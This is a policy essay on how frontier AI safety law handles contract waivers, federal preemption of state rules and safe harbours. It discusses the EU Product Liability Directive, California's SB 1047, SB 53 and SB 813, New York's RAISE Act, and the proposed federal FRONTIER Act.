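The EU's new rules on defective products go furthest in protecting people outside the contract. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and gives a right to compensation to any person whom a defective product harms, whether or not they bought it. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance reported when the directive appeared. Under article 15, a manufacturer's liability may not be "limited or excluded by a contractual provision" as far as the injured person is concerned. The directive covers products that reach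 the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.)

Suppose a model built into a medical device makes the device defective, and the device injures a patient. The patient can claim against the model's developer even if the developer's contract with the device maker disclaims all liability. The two companies can still agree between themselves who finally pays. A device maker can even promise a small software supplier that it will never seek reimbursement.

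The directive covers only death, injury and damage to personal property and data, so a bank could not use it to recover lost profits. It also compensates people only after they are harmed, and as in any other lawsuit, the company may be unable to pay all it owes. Like the EU's rules on consumer sales, it bars member states from setting stricter or weaker standards and stops companies from contracting out of it.

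### The clause that California and New York dropped

California's *SB 1047* contained the broadest non-waiver clause yet written for frontier AI. A contract term would have been "void as a matter of public policy" if it sought to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement of a liability" under the bill, or if it shifted that liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53, which became law a year later, has no equivalent beyond its protection for employees.

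New York nearly adopted the same clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act introduced that March, copied California's wording almost exactly. It also protected employees who reported dangers, and stated that this protection would not diminish their rights under a collective agreement or employment contract. The introduced bill therefore contained both parts of the one-way rule, although it preserved stronger rights under private agreements only for employees.

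The bill the legislature passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), no longer contained either provision. Instead, it let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still lets developers make that argument and restores neither provision.

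New York has what the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* calls "a new floor for AI safety", but no clause to stop contracts from weakening it. Its absence matters less for waivers, because only the state can sue under the RAISE Act, than for terms that pass the cost of a penalty to a customer or keep a breach secret, which the act does not mention. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a separate bill to stop workers from signing away their rights under the state's Labor Law, as Kaufman Dolowich's *New York Legislature Approves Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act* (2026) explains. Even if the governor signs it, that bill would not fill the gap, because the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law.

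Neither state forbids a developer to promise more than the law requires. Both acts describe their duties as cumulative with those "imposed under other law", but the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Wolens*, the air-miles case, suggests that this phrase may not cover contracts. Both acts also preserve "rights or remedies under existing law", which could well include the right to sue for breach of contract. A drafter could remove the doubt about contracts by adding one sentence.

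### Unions that have bargained above the statute

Workplace agreements offer the best evidence so far that people will agree to stronger AI protections than the law requires. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), from the EU agency that studies working life, describes a 2024 agreement between the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr and the trade union 3F. Under the agreement, Hilfr takes full responsibility for its algorithms' decisions, such as assigning jobs or rating cleaners. It must explain and justify those decisions, and workers can contest them through Denmark's labour dispute system. Eurofound says this goes beyond what EU rules require.

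Other agreements are less specific. Deutsche Telekom and its works council have agreed that AI must not harm employees' safety, health or fundamental rights. Spanish banking and insurance agreements include clauses on how employers may introduce AI, mostly to protect workers from indiscriminate use of algorithms and make decisions more transparent. In France, the share of company agreements that mention AI doubled between 2018 and 2023.

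Still, such agreements are uncommon. In a survey of service-sector unions in 32 countries, only 20% reported an agreement that addressed AI, while 42% said they were discussing the subject with employers. The AI Act also had little to do with the Danish agreement, since the Act came into force only in August 2024. The examples show that a well-organised group can win better terms when the law allows it, but the future victims of an AI catastrophe have no union to negotiate for them.

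### A model clause and five contract terms

A frontier AI statute could include the whole one-way rule in four short parts:

> (1) A contract term is void to the extent that it waives, narrows or delays a duty or right under this Act, hinders the Act's enforcement, or hinders anyone from reporting a breach, a safety incident or a catastrophic risk to a public authority. (2) A developer must itself bear any penalty under this Act. A term that makes a customer or user pay or reimburse the penalty is void. (3) Where a term is void, the duty in this Act takes its place and the rest of the contract stands. (4) This Act does not limit any contract term that gives more protection against catastrophic risk than the Act requires.

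The first two parts adapt SB 1047's clause and extend SB 53's protection to people other than employees. The third follows the Polish Labour Code, and the fourth treats contracts as the AI Act treats collective agreements. A Californian drafter might add the state's stock phrase for waivers, "contrary to public policy and void and unenforceable", which appears in *CA SB82*, a consumer law.

Suppose the statute containing this clause entitles business customers to notice of serious incidents within 72 hours and requires a similar report to the state, along with a yearly independent audit like the one SB 1047 would have required.

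| Contract term | Result | Part of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will tell the bank about incidents within 24 hours | Survives | 4 |
| No auditor may examine the version of the model built for this customer | Void; the statutory audit goes ahead | 1 and 3 |
| The customer will reimburse any penalty the developer incurs | Void | 2 |
| The customer may not use the model for virology, even where the law allows it | Survives | 4 |
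| An outside tester may not tell anyone about dangerous results | Void for reports to public authorities; otherwise survives | 1 |

The 24-hour notice is the easiest case, but it does not replace the report to the state. If the bank agreed to a late report to the state in return for faster notice, the term allowing the late report would be void.

The parties cannot cancel an audit that the statute requires, but if the bank had negotiated an extra audit, it could later give that up. The clause protects the bank's freedom to ask for more than the statute requires, without obliging it to keep what it obtained.

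The indemnity is void because it would remove the penalty's deterrent effect. A developer that faces a 10% chance of a $1 million fine has an expected loss of $100,000, which it can weigh against the cost of compliance. If a solvent customer has promised to reimburse the fine, the expected loss falls to about zero, even though the state can still collect from the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million for any violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. A large customer could absorb these sums as part of the price.

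Part 2 is deliberately stricter than the Product Liability Directive, which lets companies divide the cost of compensation among themselves. It matters who pays a penalty because the penalty is meant to change the developer's behaviour, whereas compensation has mostly served its purpose once the victim has the money, whichever company paid. The clause covers only penalties under the statute, so a developer can still seek reimbursement from a customer whose misuse of the model injured someone else.

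The ban on virology remains valid because it adds a limit that the law lacks and removes no statutory protection. But a similar ban, in which a developer barred customers from testing its model for dangerous capabilities, might prevent some misuse while also stopping outsiders from finding faults. Part 1 would protect anyone who reported a fault to the authorities, but it would not give customers a right to look for one.

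Part 1 of the clause would change current law most for outside testers. California and New York both require a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, but neither act overrides a confidentiality agreement that forbids a tester or customer to use that channel. The model clause would, but the developer could still bar the tester from selling its secrets to a competitor or giving them to a newspaper. Both states already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which weakens the argument that a report to the authorities would expose trade secrets.

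### The main objections

Developers and many federal politicians would prefer a single national standard, because a different minimum in every state could be expensive to follow and might add little safety. Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies will invest more in safety if they know in advance what counts as enough. Others think regulators should enforce the promises companies already make, which can change faster than a statute. Some object to letting private agreements raise the minimum, since this allows a few companies to restrict what the public, or an elected government, may do with a powerful technology. Judges may find it hard to decide whether a term that is stricter in one respect and looser in another strengthens a safeguard. A legal minimum may discourage extra effort if companies treat it as a target or fear that voluntary measures will later become compulsory. A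 rule that prevents private parties from relaxing a safeguard may also keep a useless one in force until the legislature repeals it. A right to stronger terms does little for outsiders if only the two companies that signed the contract can enforce them.

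## The case for a single national standard

Supporters of a single national standard want Congress to set safety duties for frontier developers and to stop the states from adding to them. OpenAI and the sponsors of the leading House bill accept that developers should have legal duties but object to each state writing its own.

### What its supporters argue

The most familiar argument is that a developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so following one set of rules would cost it less than following fifty. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praises uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* warns of "chaos at the state level".

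Some differences between states add little work. A developer that reports within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow also meets California's longer deadline for most incidents. Duplicated work is more expensive. If ten states each required their own audit at $2 million apiece, a developer would pay $20 million for what might be much the same inspection. Conflicting definitions also add work, because a company must determine what counts as an incident in each state.

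For frontier safety, divergence among state laws is still mostly a forecast. OpenAI itself observes that California, New York and Illinois have aligned on the core elements of their laws. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the state AI laws then in effect put no significant burden on developers. He conceded that premature rules can be hard to undo, which is a reasonable argument for Congress to act before the states diverge. But states can also correct themselves, as Colorado did when it replaced its much-criticised AI Act with a lighter law before Congress acted.

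The argument from national security is stronger. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock argues that advanced AI may soon need serious regulation and that only the federal government has the resources and authority for the job. Since it can't build the expertise in a few months, he thinks it should start now. His example is audits. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to write rules on what that means for AI. Because developers pay their own auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest.

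Supporters also want one authority answerable for the result. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock objects that the government improvised, using powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it, and the developer could challenge the order at a hearing and then in court. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on that ground.

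*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill authorises no funding and gives no hiring authority to the new Under Secretary who would run the system. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for the government's existing AI testing centre, which now has about $15 million. An office with few staff would be a poor substitute for the state regulators it displaced.

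Finally, state laws affect people who had no say in them. A developer is unlikely to train separate models for California and Texas, so a California rule about training shapes the model that Texans use. The Constitution gives Texans only limited protection against this. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Bullock, who opposes most preemption proposals, agrees that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier development.

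Weak state rules also affect people in other states. If a model trained under one state's lax rules helps someone attack another state's power grid, the victims had no vote on those rules either. Congress could address that danger with a national minimum, and it needs a national maximum only to protect people from other states' overly strict rules.

### The reply from supporters of a federal floor

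Supporters of a federal floor accept much of this argument. But they say Congress can build expertise, fund a strong regulator and set uniform basic duties while still letting states go further, as it did in the Clean Air Act.

Their main worry is that a ceiling would block state laws that have not been written yet. Bullock expects the risks to grow as models improve, and states to respond in 2027, 2028 and 2029 with laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, so a ceiling could leave the country with 2026 rules for far more capable systems. Buzbee makes the general point that only the federal government can correct a federal mistake under a ceiling, which matters more when the technology changes this quickly.

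Bullock also appeals to history. Cities were the first to regulate electricity, because early power plants could supply customers only a few miles away. States began taking over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate wholesale sales, Congress gave a federal commission control of those sales. The airline law of 1978 displaced state rules on rates, routes and services but left states free to license pilots and zone the land around airports. In both cases, Congress knew what it was displacing. But the electricity settlement took about half a century, and supporters of a national standard can fairly answer that AI is developing too fast to wait that long.

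They also have a political answer. A bill normally needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate, and many Republicans want preemption in return for new duties on companies. Without a ceiling on state law, there may therefore be no federal duties at all. Bullock would accept what he calls "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress displaces only the kinds of state law that it replaces. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also proposes narrow, conditional preemption. The disagreement in Congress has increasingly been about how closely the ceiling must match the federal duties.

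### What each federal proposal would do to stricter state laws

Congress's first serious attempt to override state AI laws offered the states nothing in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on almost all state laws aimed at AI, and that summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Congress had enacted none of the later proposals by early December 2026.

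| Date | Proposal | Effect on stricter state safety laws | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order | No direct effect; agencies told to challenge them | Signed |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress to displace state AI laws | Recommendation |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Three-year bar on laws "specifically regulating" model development | Discussion draft |
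| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar, with no end date, on new state duties in three areas of catastrophic risk | Referred to two House committees |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Would override state AI laws, to an unknown extent | No text published when reported |
| November 2026 | Plans from Trahan and from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Would preserve stronger state protections | Proposals |

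President Trump's order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to pressure states through funding conditions and federal rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then. EPIC is right that a president can't repeal a state law by order. But its claim that no agency can erase state law is too broad, since an agency using power Congress gave it can sometimes displace state law, as the car-safety regulator did in *Geier*.

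In its framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to act or hold back on seven priorities, which the law firm Manatt describes in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. The framework did not change developers' duties under state law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then released a detailed draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates AI model development. States could still have regulated what happens after a model's release and enforced laws that apply to everyone.

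The draft's federal duties resembled the state ones but were looser in places. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have had 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The draft would probably have displaced New York's 72-hour rule, giving developers there five times as long to report most incidents.

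People disagreed about how many other laws the draft would displace. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed two California laws, one on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarking. Bullock thought the list would be much longer, because courts usually look at what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did with California's slaughterhouse rules. On his reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law that forbids developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Some states' rules on children's chatbots might have been displaced too, if companies could satisfy them only by retraining a model. Safety advocates also thought the federal half of the bargain was too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one group complained the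 plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing anything that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reports to governments. States would keep their powers over children's safety, over how businesses and other users deploy AI, and over their own purchases.

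The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supports the bill, according to *ICYMI* from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject than the June draft but would last longer, because its bar on state laws has no end date. That bar also covers more companies than the bill's main duties do. Section 9 protects AI developers of any size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, only developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must publish a frontier AI framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company with annual revenue of $600 million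 that has trained a frontier model and spent $800 million on AI in that time must now publish a framework under California law. Under the bill, it would only have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, and California could probably no longer require the framework.

The word "new" in section 9 could refer to duties that states create after the Act passes, which would spare the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, or to any duty beyond the Act's own. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws", but Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at those three states' existing statutes. A court would start with the text, which supports either reading.

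*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill also omits the June draft's industry-wide protection for whistleblowers, which employees could not waive. California's ban on contracts that silence safety staff would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosure "by a developer" and an employee who reports a danger is not the developer.

Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a model's release. It would also override state AI laws. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether it would displace only similar state laws or many others.

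The latest House proposals move back towards a floor. On November 19, 2026, Trahan and a separate bipartisan group released plans that would preserve stronger state protections. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the group's plan, which is not yet a bill. All of these proposals have little time left, because any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

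### What a ceiling on states does to private promises

In *Wolens*, passengers could enforce an airline's own promises even though Illinois could not impose duties of its own. *Cipollone* shows how much such results depend on the words Congress chooses. Rose Cipollone, who had lung cancer after decades of smoking, sued cigarette makers in 1983. Federal law provided that no requirement "based on smoking and health" could be "imposed under State law" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes.

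The lead opinion held that this displaced claims that the advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. The claim based on the company's express promises survived. So did claims that the companies had lied about important facts, since those rested on a general duty not to deceive rather than on a special rule about smoking. The airline passengers lost their fraud claim partly because the corresponding phrase in the airline law, "relating to", was broader.

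Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act looks more like the cigarette law. It blocks requirements that a state adopts or enforces, and it preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Ordinary contract law fits that description, so a bank could very probably still enforce a 24-hour notice clause. A state could probably also use its general consumer-fraud law to sue a developer that lies about its published framework.

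A state AI law entitling every business customer to notice within 72 hours would be more likely to be invalidated. Section 9 defines transparency to include disclosures to any "other person", which is broad enough to cover a notice to a customer about catastrophic risk. If the 72-hour right were invalidated, any non-waiver clause attached to it would have no effect.

Private promises are therefore likely to survive the ceiling, but they can't fully replace the state laws it removes. A developer can promise fast notice to a large bank and refuse it to a small hospital, or drop the promise when the contract comes up for renewal.

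### When courts read a minimum as a maximum

Courts can read a ceiling into a law that does not expressly set one. Alexis Geier was badly hurt in 1992 when her 1987 Honda, which had seat belts but no airbag, hit a tree. She argued that Honda should have installed an airbag. The federal safety standard for that model year required carmakers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of their cars, and the statute expressly preserved common-law liability, so the standard looked like a floor.

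Five of the nine justices nevertheless ruled against her. The Transportation Department had chosen to introduce the devices gradually and encourage a mix of them, partly because it feared a public backlash. A jury verdict that every such car needed an airbag would have obstructed that plan. The savings clause stopped the statute's express preemption clause from blocking her claim, but did not protect it from the ordinary rule that state law gives way when it obstructs a federal purpose.

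*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) involved a passenger who died in a minivan while wearing a lap belt. Federal rules let the manufacturer choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat, and Mazda argued that a lawsuit could not take away that choice. All eight justices who heard the case disagreed. The regulator had allowed the choice largely because it doubted that shoulder belts in those seats were worth the cost. Preserving the choice was not an important aim of the rule, so a jury could require more than the rule did.

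The Court had also refused to find a ceiling in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost much of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a dangerous method. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's warning label, and the manufacturer argued that state law could not require a stronger one. The FDA had recently asserted that its labelling rules were both a floor and a ceiling, but the Court held by six votes to three that they were only a floor. It reasoned that a manufacturer could strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, and that Congress had long known about state lawsuits over drug warnings and had not stopped them.

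These cases depend largely on why the regulator did not require more. Others may usually still demand a stronger measure if the regulator merely thought it too expensive to require of everyone, but they may be barred from doing so if the regulator thought it would do harm. An AI regulator might, for instance, delay publication of dangerous test results so that attackers could not use them before developers had fixed the fault. A state order to publish immediately could then fail for the same reason as Geier's claim, even under a statute that described its duties as minimum requirements.

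European law has its own example in *Laval* (2007). Laval, a Latvian company, sent workers to renovate a school at Vaxholm in Sweden. Swedish unions demanded that it sign their collective agreement and negotiate pay, and blockaded the site when it refused. An EU directive listed the minimum conditions that a host country must guarantee to workers sent from abroad. The directive also seemed to protect better terms outright, since it said the list did not prevent the application of terms "more favourable to workers".

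The EU's Court of Justice held that Sweden could not rely on that sentence to make foreign companies go beyond the listed minimums. The judges reasoned that the directive would otherwise lose its effect, since it was meant to let companies know in advance which conditions they had to meet abroad. They also held that the unions' blockade unjustifiably restricted the freedom to provide services across borders. A foreign employer could still voluntarily sign a more generous agreement. In 2018 the EU widened the directive's guarantee from minimum rates of pay to all mandatory elements of pay in the host country.

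*Laval* shows that a clause protecting terms above a legal minimum may cover only those a company offers freely, not those it accepts under pressure. Hard bargaining always involves some pressure, so an AI law meant to let customers or unions bargain above its minimum should explicitly protect agreements reached that way.

### Drafting the federal clause

A Congress that wanted a floor for both states and private parties could write:

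> (1) This Act sets minimum requirements. A State may require more protection against catastrophic risk, and a State requirement does not obstruct the purposes of this Act merely because it is stricter. (2) Nothing in this Act limits a contract, collective agreement or public commitment that gives more protection than this Act requires, whether the developer offered that protection or agreed to it in negotiations.

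The second half of paragraph 1 responds to *Geier*, where a clause preserving liability was not enough. Paragraph 2 covers private promises separately so that nobody has to infer their status from an airline case. Its closing words respond to *Laval*. The clause would not protect a state rule that made it impossible to obey federal law. For example, if a federal order required a developer to keep a test result secret and a state required publication, the federal order would prevail.

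A Congress that preferred a single national standard could keep paragraph 2 and replace paragraph 1:

> (1) While a duty under this Act is in force and binds a developer, no State may impose a further duty on that developer on the same subject, whether the State law was enacted before or after this Act. This paragraph expires three years after enactment.

This version removes the doubt about the word "new". It also lets a state regulate the company with $800 million of AI spending, because the federal duty to publish a framework does not bind that company. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the FRONTIER Act might displace state laws and then be struck down in court. This version addresses that risk, because states could impose their own duties again if a court struck down a federal one.

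The single standard would also need a federal non-waiver clause. If Congress displaced a state's notice law, that state could no longer protect a customer who had signed a contract accepting a later deadline for notice.

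## The case for safe harbours

Under a safe harbour, a developer that follows an approved code or passes an approved audit gains a legal presumption that it has complied, or protection from some liability. Supporters expect this to do more for safety than a bare legal minimum, because it gives developers a reason to let outside experts examine their work.

Supporters of safe harbours argue first that they give developers certainty. Under a statute that requires "reasonable care", a developer finds out what that means in court, years after it chose its tests. With an approved code, it knows in advance what will count as reasonable care.

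They also argue that experts can revise a code faster than a legislature can amend a statute. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI, as saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing expert verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law".

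Safe harbours matter most where a legislature lacks the votes to make a safeguard compulsory. In 2025 Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described a California proposal under which safety standards would be voluntary, but developers that met them would be eligible for "certain legal protections".

### One accident under four protections

The benefit to a developer depends on how strong the protection is. Suppose an AI model driving a delivery van hits and kills a pedestrian at dusk. The model had passed an approved audit, which tested it only in daylight. The developer released the model even though its own records showed two near misses at dusk. The pedestrian's family sues for $3 million, claiming the developer was careless.

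| Effect of passing the audit | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Whether the developer was careless; the jury weighs the audit against the near misses | The family may well win |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Whether the family can produce evidence of carelessness; if so, the jury decides as usual | The family may win if it obtains the records |
| Affirmative defence | Whether the developer can prove that it had a valid certificate on the day | The developer wins |
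| Immunity | Whether the law allows the claim at all | The court dismisses the case, perhaps before the family sees any records |

A presumption that the developer took reasonable care can add little, because a person who sues for carelessness normally has to prove it anyway. It helps the developer most against a plaintiff who can't get its internal documents. A legislature can strengthen the presumption by requiring unusually clear evidence to overcome it.

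An affirmative defence and immunity both defeat the family's claim, but immunity can also keep the near misses secret. Either can have exceptions, most often for deliberate harm.

### California's bill lost its shield

California's SB 813 originally offered an affirmative defence, but the enacted law provides the weakest of the four protections. Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. A valid certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct.

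The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) called this "near total immunity". The immunity would have covered companies that used a certified model as well as its developer. The committee imagined a fleet operator that notices serious faults in a certified driving system but sends the vehicles out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could have recovered nothing from the operator or the developer. Because the immunity excluded only intentional misconduct, a company would have been legally safer if it never looked for faults.

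Trial lawyers and business groups both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies can already tell a court they followed a good standard, and that they deserve no protection for following a bad one. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill had no objective test for terms such as "heightened care". This is a problem for supporters, because a vague code can't give companies the certainty they want.

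McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of reasonable care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which a victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The bill stalled in May 2025, and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later rewrite removed the presumption too.

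Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. If the trial lawyers were right about existing law, that gives developers little they didn't already have. The act doesn't require audits, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

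A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations", the expert auditors that the act will recognise. Developers may pay these auditors, but the payment may not depend on the result. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

### Illinois and OpenAI

Illinois considered a much more generous safe harbour in 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

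Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the shield covered only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A merely careless developer could therefore have owed damages for one death but not for a hundred. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", since companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable even when they are not at fault.

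OpenAI testified for the bill, and the bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI disowned the liability shield in written testimony, which X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026) dates to May 12. The company said that it had supported the bill for other reasons and that some people had taken its silence on liability as an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept in full because the shield was the bill's central provision.

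OpenAI and Anthropic then supported SB 315, which requires outside audits and has no such shield. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously on May 27 (Settra, 2026, *The Framework Podcast 06.02.2026*) and later became law. The companies' support weakens the argument that developers will accept outside scrutiny only in return for legal protection.

### Federal verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would make them compulsory for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A licensed verifier would judge whether each company's safeguards were good enough that the benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risks. The verifier would report at least every six months and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding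 an imminent danger.

The bill gives immunity to the verifier but not to the developer. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. The reason for this protection is that few small auditing firms would take on work that might expose them to claims for billions of dollars.

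Fathom wants competing verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this bill, the threat of losing a licence would provide almost all of that accountability. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved proved too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That could be a strong incentive, but only if the new federal office has enough staff to investigate. Developers would also choose their own verifiers, and the Californian committee shared Bullock's worry that paid checkers compete by being lenient.

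Other states are trying the idea more cautiously. Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill for a voluntary pilot, as Transformer reports, and Virginia has ordered a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU gives developers a milder form of protection. Article 53 of the AI Act sets duties for all developers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documents. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", including a duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, that means a first report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach or ten days of a death.

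Until a harmonised standard is available, developers may rely on the code to show that they comply with articles 53 and 55. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Following one has a stronger effect than following the code, because under article 40 the developer is presumed to comply with the law, but only "to the extent that" the standard covers the duty. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply. The Commission must also consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

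The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

Most leading Western developers thus joined a code that makes it easier to deal with the regulator but does not protect them from victims' claims. If the van's developer had signed, the pedestrian's family could still seek compensation in court. The comparison with a purely voluntary scheme is imperfect, though, because the AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign, and signing is the simplest way to show compliance.

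Expert standards have not always arrived sooner than legislation. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, relied on harmonised standards that were in development for years. Their lateness was a main reason the EU postponed those rules to 2027.

### State laws that credit the NIST framework

Some American states have tied legal protection to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave companies an affirmative defence if they found and fixed a violation themselves and also followed the framework or a similar standard.

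On May 14, 2026, Colorado replaced the act that provided that defence with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law removed both the duty of reasonable care and the affirmative defences, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. Companies lost little with the defences because the duty behind them was removed too.

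Texas still gives companies partial credit for following the framework. Under a law in force since January 2026, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's guide to generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence would not help the van's developer against a claim by the family.

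The framework is a weak basis for stronger protection. It describes how companies should organise their work on risk but sets few measurable limits, so a developer could follow it carefully and still release a dangerous model.

### How a code becomes a ceiling

If a certificate protects a company from lawsuits, the company has less reason to do more than the certificate requires. For this reason, the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the first version of SB 813 was "setting a ceiling."

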